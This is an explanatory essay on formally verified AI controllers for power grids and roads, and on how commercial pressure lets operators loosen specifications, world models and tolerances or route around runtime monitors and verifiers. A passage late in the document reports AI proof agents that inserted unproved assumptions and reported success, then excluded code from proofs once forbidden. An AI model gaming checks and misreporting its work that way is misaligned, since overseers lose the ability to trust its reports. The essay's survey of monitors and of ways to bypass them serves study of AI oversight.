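# Economic pressure to relax formal guarantees on AI systems that run infrastructure

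## What does a verified AI controller guarantee?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Chip makers apply it to processor designs, and engineers have applied it to parts of aircraft and spacecraft software. In recent years a group of AI researchers has proposed extending it to AI systems that run physical infrastructure, such as power grids, transport networks and water supply. Under the proposal, an AI system may act on the infrastructure only with a formal guarantee, which is a computer-checked proof that the system will stay within stated safety limits.

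Supporters of verified AI controllers expect them to earn a good deal of money, and expect those earnings to lead more operators to adopt the method. But a limit that stops a controller from causing a blackout also stops it from doing some harmless and profitable things, so whoever collects the profit has a lasting reason to loosen the limit. To judge how serious this concern is, we need to know fairly precisely what the guarantee covers.

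### The parts of a guarantee

The standard account is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, because testers who find no failure may have missed one. They instead want a quantitative guarantee, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

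An AI system that dispatches power on a grid can illustrate all of these. Every five minutes it decides how much each power station and battery should feed into the grid, so that supply meets demand cheaply without overloading any transmission line.

The world model is the mathematical description of the environment and of how the controller's actions affect it. For the dispatcher, it would contain the equations for power flow, the output limits of each station, the failure rates of equipment, and the range over which demand and wind may vary. It only has to describe enough of the world to express the safety limits. Some of its uncertainty is expressed as probabilities, such as the chance that a generator trips. Where nobody can defend a probability, the model can use a range instead, and the proof then has to hold for every value in that range.

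The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable and the highest acceptable probability of a violation. For a power grid, it might require that no line exceeds its rating and that the frequency stays within half a hertz of its target. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the specification should encode society's tolerance for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

The verifier is the program that checks whether the controller meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and count only levels 8 and above as strong. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the model, never exceeds the stated figure. The verifier may also issue a proof certificate, a record of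 the proof that a trusted program of a few hundred lines can check independently. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but an untrusted AI system can do it because the trusted program checks the result.

Put together, the guarantee is a relation: controller *C* satisfies specification *S* with violation probability at most *p*, relative to model *M*, over horizon *T*. In symbols,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{m,C}[\,S \text{ fails before } T\,] \le p \quad \text{for every } m \in M,$$

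where *M* is a set containing one model for each way of filling in the bare ranges. The paper's appendix has a similar definition, under which a system qualifies when the verifier's result for it lies in "some permissible set". The mathematics does not fix that set. Somebody has to choose it.

Suppose engineers prove the relation for the dispatcher with *p* at one in a million and *T* at one day. Tomorrow's risk could still be higher than one in a million, because the model used in the proof may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. A dispatcher that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in a hundred thousand, which would be a superb model, the allowance for model error is about 0.29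 per cent, or one day in 350. That is nearly 3,000 times the risk in the proof. These inputs are invented, and the bound is pessimistic because a wrong model need not lead to an overload. Still, the calculation suggests that the practical safety of a verified controller depends mostly on the quality of the model and on the margin, the distance between normal operation and the point at which engineers expect harm.

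A certificate for a physical system is often a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be below a chosen threshold wherever the system can start and above it wherever the system is unsafe, and no possible step may take it from below the threshold to above. The number therefore stays below the threshold, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

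Finding such a function for a large system is the hard part, but research on it has moved quickly. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) trained neural networks to serve as barrier certificates for monotone systems, in which a higher state or input never produces a lower response. This property let them check a finite number of boundary cells instead of sampling the whole space of states. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of state variables, whereas older methods need exponentially many. They certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where rival methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. All the benchmarks were simulated, including some power-system models, and the certificates hold for the simulator.

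Verification is more limited for dispatch itself. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) concerns neural networks that choose generator settings under the physics of alternating current. Verification puts an upper bound on how far the network can exceed an operating limit, whatever the input. If the bound rules out any violation, the settings are safe; if not, the operator at least knows the worst overload to expect. The exact methods scale poorly, and engineers can mostly use them only after training, on networks of moderate size and with linear constraints, whereas realistic grid models are nonlinear.

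### The monitor and the backup controller

Given those limits, many engineers surround the main controller with simpler parts they can trust, rather than trying to prove it safe in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, called the simplex architecture. A high-performance main controller, which may be unverified, proposes commands, and a runtime monitor checks whether the system is about to breach its safety limits. A simpler, more conservative backup controller provides a safe response, and decision logic selects which controller's command reaches the machine. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

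The switch to the backup controller has to come early, because physical systems have inertia. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. Designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts, and they switch to the backup as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. On the grid, a state would be recoverable if a conventional dispatch rule with ample reserves could keep every line within its rating.

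*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that a system can be kept safe even if its backup controller is unverified. At each step the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a plan that ends in a condition the system can safely hold forever. A decision module checks the plan by simulation or by computing every state the system could reach. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check runs out of time, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier, which has already passed. The safety proof is by induction, since the first stored plan is safe and only another safe plan can replace it. In one simulation, fifteen F-16s crossed a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, although the neural networks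 steering them caused a collision when run without these checks. The method assumes an accurate model of the system.

Mehmood and colleagues point out that this kind of safety is easy to achieve on its own, since a module that rejects every new plan is perfectly safe. They therefore also prove a result they call transparency: if the main controller issues only recoverable commands, and the planner and the decision module are both optimal, then the main controller stays in charge at every step. For an infrastructure operator, the economic value lies in transparency, because whenever the module rejects a plan, the grid follows a more cautious and presumably more expensive one.

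Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a backup when they appear. They note that simply turning the AI off may not be enough, just as it would not be in a moving self-driving car. A power grid that has lost its dispatcher is also unsafe. They add that operators could deploy a controller for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or be replaced by a safe mode.

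### ARIA's plan and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, took up the idea in 2024 with a programme that now has a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, was the programme's founding director. In its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let an autonomous AI system operate only within agreed specifications.

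The plan depended on commercial value. ARIA was to show that AI under quantitative guarantees could beat existing operations in both performance and robustness, in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing electricity grids was first on the list of candidates, and real-time power dispatch was among the specific tasks. Dalrymple reasoned that a safe system matters only if people will accept it in place of less safe ones. He also had a larger aim, which was for the main players to agree to use frontier AI only behind such checks. He used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that they might agree if guarded AI could yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI and could make superhuman AI safe to release within fifteen years.

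In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning track of its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each new frontier model had exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the machine-learning capabilities the programme had meant to fund would be developed without ARIA's money, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth selecting. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections increasingly run over the open internet.

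ARIA then dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, the most likely source of a working grid controller, and shifted its applications work to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. ARIA had hypothesised that developers might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the revised position in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. She wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely" and that the programme would work on society's resilience instead. The £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof. Infrastructure control remains a later goal. Ammann still describes a main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller whose combined behaviour has a certificate,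 and still cites grid balancing as a use worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. She leaves open how verified products can reach real operations, through commercialisation or otherwise, "without weakening the assurance and trust story" that gives them their value.

### The worry

Ammann's question states the worry mildly, and the relation above lets us state it more precisely. An operator, the organisation that runs the infrastructure and earns money from it, uses controller *C* under the terms *S*, *p*, *M* and *T*. Some dispatch schedules would earn more but fail the check. The operator then gets the terms changed until those schedules pass (loosening), or finds a way to send commands to the grid without the verifier's approval (bypass). After loosening, the controller can still hold a valid certificate and the operator can still call it verified, although a blackout has become more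 likely. The worry is that commercial success makes loosening or bypass probable. If so, the value that ARIA relied on to spread guarantees would also weaken them.

Some loosening is sensible. A grid company that starts measuring the temperature of its lines may find that they can safely carry more than a cautious rating allowed. Loosening is troubling when revenue drives it and the evidence does not support it. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, because the operator will present a technical justification in both cases.

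Aircraft already use runtime assurance, but as of late 2026 AI controllers with a world model, a specification and a certificate are not in wide use on infrastructure. The most advanced research uses simulated benchmarks, such as those of Alavi and colleagues. The call open in November 2026 on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks the software. Such software might protect a power grid but would not dispatch its power.

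### Do proofs reach the physical world?

Some critics doubt that formal verification can guarantee how an AI controller will behave in the physical world. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has proved how an engineered machine will behave in the world. He notes that engineers used formal tools to rule out design errors in the landing computer of the Mars rover Perseverance, but no proof covered the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He thinks verification will at best yield guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls it risible to claim that anyone can build models that err only on the side of caution and still prove something useful. He likes runtime monitoring, but observes that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

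Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without specifying the exact temperature. If the model allows for everything that can happen, along with some things that cannot, a proof about the model also holds in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues include this conservatism in their definition, at least where feasible. Ammann also limits the claim to domains that science understands well and that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics or the choices of particular individuals. She considers electrical grids a good fit.

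Her reply has some force for grids. The physics of power lines is old and well tested, and engineers can at least attempt generous ranges for the doubtful parts of the model (demand, weather, equipment faults, sabotage). Hatfield-Dodds's point about monitoring is an objection to the word "guarantee" more than to the engineering, since the proof depends on *M* and the monitor is there to test *M*. But there has been no demonstration on a working grid, and his scepticism is reasonable until there is one.

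On either view, economic pressure could still weaken safety, but in different ways. If Dickson is right, the certificate describes an approximation, and most of the real safety depends on engineers' judgement of how far to trust it. An operator can press them to trust it further without changing the proof. If Ammann is right, safety comes from the model's pessimism, which costs money. A dispatcher that must allow for a rare surge in demand will keep cheap power off lines that could have carried it, day after day, while the operator collects records of days without a surge. Ammann accepts a similar tradeoff in another field, where a conservative test for dangerous viral proteins would also block some helpful gene therapies. A grid operator would lose revenue, and the obvious way to recover it is to narrow the ranges in the world model, which the verifier takes as given.

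## How can a guarantee be loosened while its proof still holds?

Narrowing the ranges in the world model is one of several ways to loosen a guarantee, and all of them can leave the proof intact. A guarantee is a conditional statement, because it covers only a world that behaves as model *M* allows. Anyone can weaken a true conditional and still have a true one. Suppose an operator replaces *S* with a less demanding specification *S*′, raises the permitted violation probability from *p* to *p*′, or cuts *M* down to a smaller set of possibilities *M*′. Every controller that passed the old check also passes the new one:

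$$\{C : C \text{ passes } (S,p,M,T)\} \subseteq \{C : C \text{ passes } (S',p',M',T)\}.$$

The set on the right also contains controllers that failed the old check. The operator is interested in these because some of them earn more. The verifier works correctly throughout, so a better verifier would not help.

An operator can weaken the specification, make the world model more optimistic or widen the tolerances. It can also leave all three unchanged and either bypass the verifier or use the controller outside the conditions for which engineers verified it.

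### A safe distance between two cars

A theorem about road traffic shows how a guarantee can be loosened while its proof still holds. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that defines when a self-driving car drives carefully enough not to cause an accident. The model's simplest theorem concerns one car following another in a single lane, and its formula is short enough to calculate by hand.

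Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate *b*<sub>lead</sub>. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react and may be accelerating at rate *a* until then. After that it brakes at *b*<sub>own</sub> or harder. If both cars start at speed *v*, the gap has to cover the difference between their stopping distances:

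$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}.$$

A car that starts at a safe distance, and responds in this way whenever the gap falls below *d*<sub>min</sub>, never hits the car in front. The proof is by induction over time. While the gap is at least *d*<sub>min</sub>, there can be no collision, and once it falls below that, the car brakes as the formula assumes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion.

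Suppose two cars are travelling at a speed *v* of 30 metres per second (108 km/h) under two sets of assumptions. If each car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap *d*<sub>min</sub>, the lane carries 3,600*v*/(*d*<sub>min</sub> + 5) cars an hour.

| | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration before responding | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Own braking, at least | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
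| Lead car's braking, at most | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Required gap | 111 m | 39 m |
| Lane capacity, cars per hour | 930 | 2,450 |

The theorem holds in both columns. A toll-road company could carry 2.6 times as many cars by changing three numbers, without commissioning a new proof. Shortening the response time cuts the gap by 28 metres, the stronger braking then cuts it by another 41, and the lower acceleration cuts the last 3.

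The edit may be justified. A computer can react faster than a person, and most cars with good tyres on a dry road brake harder than 6 m/s². To support the new figures, the company would have to test its fleet's brakes in the weather and at the levels of wear that the cars will meet. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists wet or overheated brakes, worn tyres, downhill slopes and tight curves among the things that weaken braking. The formula has no separate term for any of these, so a company that skipped the tests would get the same proof as one that ran them.

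The lead car's braking is the same in both columns, but it matters a good deal. In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's parent company, calculated the braking of six car models from published stopping distances. The figures ranged from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, so all six can brake harder than the rate used in the table.

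Suppose the lead car brakes at 12 m/s², and the car behind performs exactly as the optimistic column allows. It needs a gap of 58 metres and has 39, so it hits the stationary car in front at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. At the old gap of 111 metres, the same car would have stopped with more than 50 metres to spare. The pessimistic figures for the following car had been making up for an optimistic figure for the lead car. Engineers who correct a pessimistic assumption, even with good evidence, may remove the protection against an error in another assumption they never examined.

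Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the lead car brakes harder than the model allows, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". But with no limit on the lead car's braking, every driver would have to treat the car in front as if it were standing still, which they say does not allow a normal flow of traffic. The gap in the cautious column would then be 168 metres. They conclude that regulators should set the values.

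Regulators had set few of these assumptions by January 2022, when IEEE (2022), a professional body that writes engineering standards, presented its draft standard on them. The draft lists the quantities a safety model must bound, including the lead car's braking, but gives the bounds as symbols without numbers. IEEE found only two precedents in regulation, one of them a German rule that lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that figure, the gap in the optimistic column would be 50 metres, and the lane would carry about 1,950 cars an hour, 500 fewer than with 8 m/s². IEEE has since published a recommended practice on how to choose the values, and its *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

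Intel's open-source software library for RSS stores the parameters as configuration values so that users can adjust them even after release. In the *Parameter Discussion* that accompanies the library, Intel suggests 8 m/s² for the hardest braking, a rule of thumb from German driving schools, although it notes that modern cars can reach 12. Intel also warns that too large a difference between the weakest and hardest braking would make a car too defensive to take part in dense traffic. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), a study published by Tongji University, describes RSS as overly conservative and modifies the safe distance, aiming to make it less conservative without affecting safety. Shorter gaps can make a product more usable as well as more profitable, so greed need not be the motive in these examples.

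### Rewriting the terms

The most direct way to loosen a guarantee on a power grid is to change the specification. Engineers could take the earlier dispatcher's rule that no line may exceed its rating and add an exception allowing an excess of 10 per cent for up to fifteen minutes, on the grounds that metal takes time to heat up. A human dispatcher might use the exception twice a year, but an optimising controller might use it whenever doing so is profitable, running the line above its rating for fifteen minutes, below it for five, and then above it again. The controller would still meet the specification, even though the line might never cool properly.

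The operator can also loosen a guarantee by leaving harms out of the specification. If the specification covers only lines and frequency, a dispatcher could satisfy it by disconnecting a town each time a line came close to its limit. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises against that measure. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the controller is good at planning. An omission that did little damage under a simple controller could therefore become serious when the operator installs a more capable one.

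Both changes alter the text of the specification, so anyone who has the earlier version can find them by comparing the two versions. A regulator that receives only the latest version, with a valid certificate, would have no earlier version to compare it with.

Changes to the world model are harder to spot. If a power line is rated at 1,000 megawatts and the model allows for a sudden surge of up to 100 megawatts, the dispatcher may schedule only 900. Suppose that after a thousand days without a surge above 50 megawatts, the operator proposes to lower the model's maximum surge to 50. The dispatcher could then schedule 950. The specification and the stated probability of failure stay the same, and only one number changes in a model that may contain thousands. JPMorgan did something similar in 2012 with the risk model behind one of its trading limits.

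A thousand days without a large surge is weaker evidence for the narrower range than it seems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a lemma that shows why, and use it to argue that test mileage alone cannot establish a car's safety. If an event has a one-in-*n* chance of happening in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is at least e<sup>−2</sup>, or 13.5 per cent. If a large surge has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day, the actual chance of a thousand days without one is about 37 per cent. If the certificate requires a failure rate below one in a million per day, collecting a record long enough to support the narrower range by itself would take thousands of years. The operator needs some other reason to believe that large surges cannot happen, such as knowledge of what causes them. An auditor who finds the changed number should ask for that reason.

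Widening the tolerance *p* is the easiest change to see, because *p* is written on the certificate. An operator could also loosen the guarantee by keeping *p* the same and shortening the horizon *T*, the period to which it applies. If a failure probability of one in a thousand applies to each day instead of each year, the chance of at least one failure in a year can reach 31 per cent, assuming the days are independent.

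Lengthening the period causes a different problem, because the model has more time to go wrong. The bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, gives the minimum probability that the model stays correct for *n* steps, where ε is the chance that it is wrong at any one step. If ε is one in a million and the controller takes one step a minute, the bound is 99.9 per cent over a day (1,440 steps) and 59 per cent over a year (525,600 steps). The actual probability may be higher, but an operator that moves from daily to yearly verification still loses much of the assurance, even if the proof rules out every failure within the model.

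Daily verification helps only if the operator also compares the model with the latest measurements, and corrects the model or withdraws the controller if they disagree. Rerunning the verifier on the same model gives each day a bound of 99.9 per cent, but multiplying the 365 daily bounds gives the same 59 per cent for the year. The comparison takes skilled staff, so the operator can save money by dropping it while still renewing the certificate every morning. While a longer horizon is visible in the certificate's later expiry date, the sign of a dropped comparison is a long run of certificates that all refer to an identical model, which is suspicious on a grid where demand, weather and equipment keep changing.

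### Going around the verifier

An operator can also keep the terms strict but let some commands through unchecked. For example, the design by Mehmood and colleagues rejects a plan if its check runs out of time. An operator that finds these rejections expensive could approve such plans by default instead. The change might take a single setting, but the safety proof would no longer apply, because an unchecked plan could now replace a safe one. Unusual plans and those close to a limit probably take longest to check, so the new default would tend to approve the plans that most need checking.

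Exemptions can grow in a similar way. A grid operator might exempt batteries below one megawatt, since none of them could overload a major line by itself. A company that controlled 2,000 batteries of 0.9 megawatts each could then move 1,800 megawatts, more than many large power stations produce, without the verifier's approval. The exemption would also give the company a reason to install many small batteries instead of a few large ones.

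An override lets a person act against the verifier. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, proposed adapting RSS to cars with human drivers. Their system brakes gently when the gap becomes unsafe, and continues until the car stops, the gap is safe again or the driver switches the system off. They expected most drivers to accept the mild interventions, and a few who wanted full control to switch it off and run a higher risk. The guarantee covers a car only while the system is on. Grid operators have a better reason to want an override, because after a blackout engineers restart the network in separate pieces, which a model of the intact grid may not describe. But operators could also use the override in normal conditions when prices are high.

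Overrides normally appear in a log, so an auditor can count them and see whether they cluster at profitable hours. Exempted commands may leave no record in the verifier, because it never received them. An auditor would have to compare every command that reached the equipment with the verifier's list of approved commands to find them.

### Using a controller where the proof does not apply

A guarantee can loosen without anyone editing a setting. Suppose engineers verify a dispatcher for a regional grid with several gas plants and steady demand. Two years later, some of the gas plants have closed and a cluster of data centres has opened. If the operator keeps the dispatcher running, the certificate is still correct, but only for the old grid. Ammann raises a related problem that arises when verified products pass between organisations, where the recipient needs good reason to believe that the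 proof concerns the system in question.

The safe-distance formula has this problem because its proof assumes that the following car brakes less strongly than the lead car is allowed to. Suppose a company fits its cars with excellent brakes and enters 12 m/s² for its own braking, leaving the other optimistic figures unchanged. The formula then gives a required gap of zero at 108 km/h, although the following car needs at least 4.4 metres. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but Koopman and colleagues noticed that a car with better brakes can stop behind the final position of the car in front and still hit it on the way. They published a corrected formula, but anyone who used the old one with the new brakes would have had an unsafe gap despite relying on a famous theorem.

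Road conditions affect the required gap even more than the brakes do. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second under different braking assumptions. It ranged from 1.4 metres, when the following car could brake far harder than the lead car, to 727 metres, when the following car was on ice and the lead car had excellent grip. They note that other road users would not tolerate a gap of a kilometre on a warm summer day. A single proof for all conditions is therefore commercially unworkable, and they suggest dividing the conditions into small regions, each with its own assumptions and proof. The car estimates which region it is in and keeps the gap required there.

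This is a sensible design, and it lets a company start cautiously and permit shorter gaps in one region at a time as it gathers evidence. It also moves the uncertainty into the choice of region, as Koopman and colleagues acknowledge. A company could loosen its guarantee by making the software slower to conclude that a road is icy. Every proof would still hold for its own region, but the car would more often apply the wrong one. The same could happen on a grid that switched between a proof for calm weather and one for storms.

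The main defence is a runtime monitor that checks the world model against measurements. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the monitor should act before the car leaves the conditions the model covers, and the backup system has a smaller specification that rests on weaker assumptions. But an operator may want to relax the monitor's alarm threshold too if false alarms are costly. Use outside the verified conditions is sure to leave a trace only in the sensor records, which are useful only if the operator keeps them and somebody checks them against the model.

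### Where trust concentrates when proofs are cheap

The difficulty of writing proofs used to give some protection against loosening. An operator will not ask for many changes to a specification if each one takes specialists months of work. AI is removing that labor, and Ammann expects fleets of AI agents to take over the search for proofs. As this work scales up, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A proof checker can catch a faulty proof, but someone still has to judge whether the specification and the world model are right.

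If proofs become easy to produce, an operator seeking permission to do more could also have AI agents try thousands of variants of the model and the specification overnight, and keep the most profitable one that passes. Each variant might look reasonable by itself, but selecting for profit would favour variants that happen to underestimate an expensive risk. The chosen variant would therefore probably understate risk more than a typical candidate. This is a conjecture, but the procedure needs only the proof search that Ammann's programme is trying to make routine.

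Research on ordinary software shows that experts can easily miss a weak specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because it didn't require the result to include all the common elements. Automated checks found this gap, along with three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed.

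The checks start from examples of correct inputs and outputs, alter the outputs to make them wrong, and count how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. A similar test might work for a power grid. A regulator could keep a library of harmful dispatch schedules, including those that led to past blackouts, and run every new version of the specification against it. If a new version accepted schedules that the previous one rejected, the operator would have to explain why. The test would only be as good as the library. Lahiri makes the same point about software, where the altered outputs have to resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make. The test would also miss an optimistic world model if the specification stayed the same.

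Ammann wants tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that let them trace each choice and change to its source. Such tools could make loosening far easier to detect than it is in ordinary control software, where many assumptions are never written down. But they don't settle who decides whether a specification is right. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". This is reassuring for a program that compares two lists, because the user wants the correct answer. On a power grid, the user is the operator, but most of the people who would lose power in a blackout are its customers. The operator will notice within a day if the specification rules out a profitable schedule, but may not notice for years that it allows a dangerous one.

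## Why would success make operators want to loosen it?

A formal guarantee costs an operator money in two ways. Somebody has to produce the proof, and the operator must stay within the proved limits and give up whatever it could have earned outside them. Engineers treat these as separate problems. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews ways of supervising unverified controllers and has separate criteria for "the conservatism imposed on performance" and the effort of certification.

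AI is making proofs much cheaper to produce. It may also increase the revenue operators forgo by staying within the limits, because a more capable controller can find more profitable things to do outside them.

### The falling cost of proof

Any safety measure that costs money gives developers a reason to skip it. Dalrymple and colleagues call this cost a "safety tax", and argue that formal guarantees may keep it low. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests, and presumably pay for it again, with every new AI system, but they can reuse a specification and a method of verification. If those cost £20 million to develop and each proof costs £200,000, verifying the first controller costs £20.2 million, but the average over a hundred controllers is £400,000.

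Until recently, proving most software correct would have cost more than the bugs did. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line.

By 2026, AI agents could do much of the work of verifying software. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent the 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) at the core of Iris, a framework for verifying concurrent programs. The agent proved them all without expert help in about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes each. An expert can take days to prove one of the harder lemmas. Earlier automated provers had proved 12 to 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted, most of which were easier.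 People had already written the statements of the Iris lemmas, so the 380 hours don't include the work of deciding what to prove.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, measured human supervision as AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software. For one encryption scheme, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of a junior developer's work. He estimates that this reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, but warns that this single comparison is only illustrative. For most of the collection, the agents proved only that the programs would not crash or misuse memory, which is much less than proving that they do the right thing.

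Large proofs are still expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that AI proofs of the 70,000 to 140,000 goals in seL4's history would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million in model fees. For comparison, 20 person-years of specialist work would cost $4 million at $200,000 a year. Prices are still falling. The system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) produced program proofs for up to 30.9 per cent less than its strongest rival. In a talk published by Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, a speaker quoted a Microsoft engineer as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

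All of this evidence comes from software. A proof about a power grid must also account for continuous physics and uncertain weather, so its cost may fall more slowly. But the downward trend is clear enough, and it supports Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that developers will have less reason to skip verification.

AI agents that write proofs can also loosen the guarantees themselves. When Philipp's agent could not prove some of its obligations, it inserted statements telling the prover to assume them, and reported success. Philipp forbade this, and the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof instead. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent that can edit the proof file may weaken or delete the theorem it was meant to prove, so their system checks that every target is still there, unaltered. In these cases the agents loosened the guarantee because that was the easiest way to finish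 the task, even though nobody stood to earn anything from it.

### The revenue outside the limits

The second cost recurs for as long as the controller runs. Balancing Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Suppose a verified dispatcher could save 1 per cent of that and a less restricted one 2 per cent. The verified dispatcher would be a success, saving £70 million a year, but the operator would give up another £70 million a year by keeping it within its limits. That is 350 times the £200,000 assumed above for a proof. Operators also can't spread this cost over many systems, because even if a hundred grids use the same specification, each gives up its own savings.

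Better engineering can recover some of the revenue without weakening the guarantee. A safety filter is a program that changes a controller's command whenever that command would take the system outside a set of safe states. An ordinary filter makes the smallest change that works at that moment, which may steer the system into states that need many more corrections. The filter in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) chooses among the safe commands using a learned estimate of future corrections. A poor estimate can reduce performance, but the paper proves that the system still stays in the safe set.

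A safety filter, even one that plans ahead, can choose only among commands that the guarantee allows. If the most profitable schedule requires other commands, better planning cannot recover all the profit. Better controllers earn more within the limits, which makes the limits easier to accept, but they also find more opportunities outside them, which gives operators more reason to loosen them. Which effect is larger probably varies by system.

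### How much margin is worth keeping?

A small model with invented numbers shows how an operator might weigh this revenue against safety. Suppose a grid company holds back *m* per cent of its transmission capacity as margin. Each percentage point costs it £2 million a year. The chance of a major outage in any year is

$$p(m) = 0.2\,e^{-m/2},$$

which is 20 per cent with no margin and falls by about 39 per cent with each point added. A major outage costs society £2 billion, of which the company bears £50 million.

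The company's expected yearly cost is 2*m* + 50*p*(*m*), in millions of pounds. It should add margin until a little more would cost as much as it saves, which happens when 2 = 5e<sup>−*m*/2</sup>, or *m* = 2 ln 2.5 ≈ 1.8 points. Somebody who counted the full £2 billion would get *m* = 2 ln 100 ≈ 9.2 points. More generally, if each point costs *c* and an outage costs *L* to whoever is choosing, the best margin is

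$$m^* = 2\ln\frac{L}{10c}.$$

Now suppose that better AI doubles what the company could earn from each point of capacity.

| Yearly cost of each point of margin | Company's best margin | Outage risk per year | Society's best margin | Outage risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 1.8 points | 8% | 9.2 points | 0.2% |
| £4 million | 0.4 points | 16% | 7.8 points | 0.4% |

Both margins shrink because capacity has become more valuable. Some loosening is therefore efficient, and society should accept slightly more risk to use that capacity. But the company wants to go much further. The gap between the two margins is 7.4 points in both rows because it depends only on how much of the loss the company bears.

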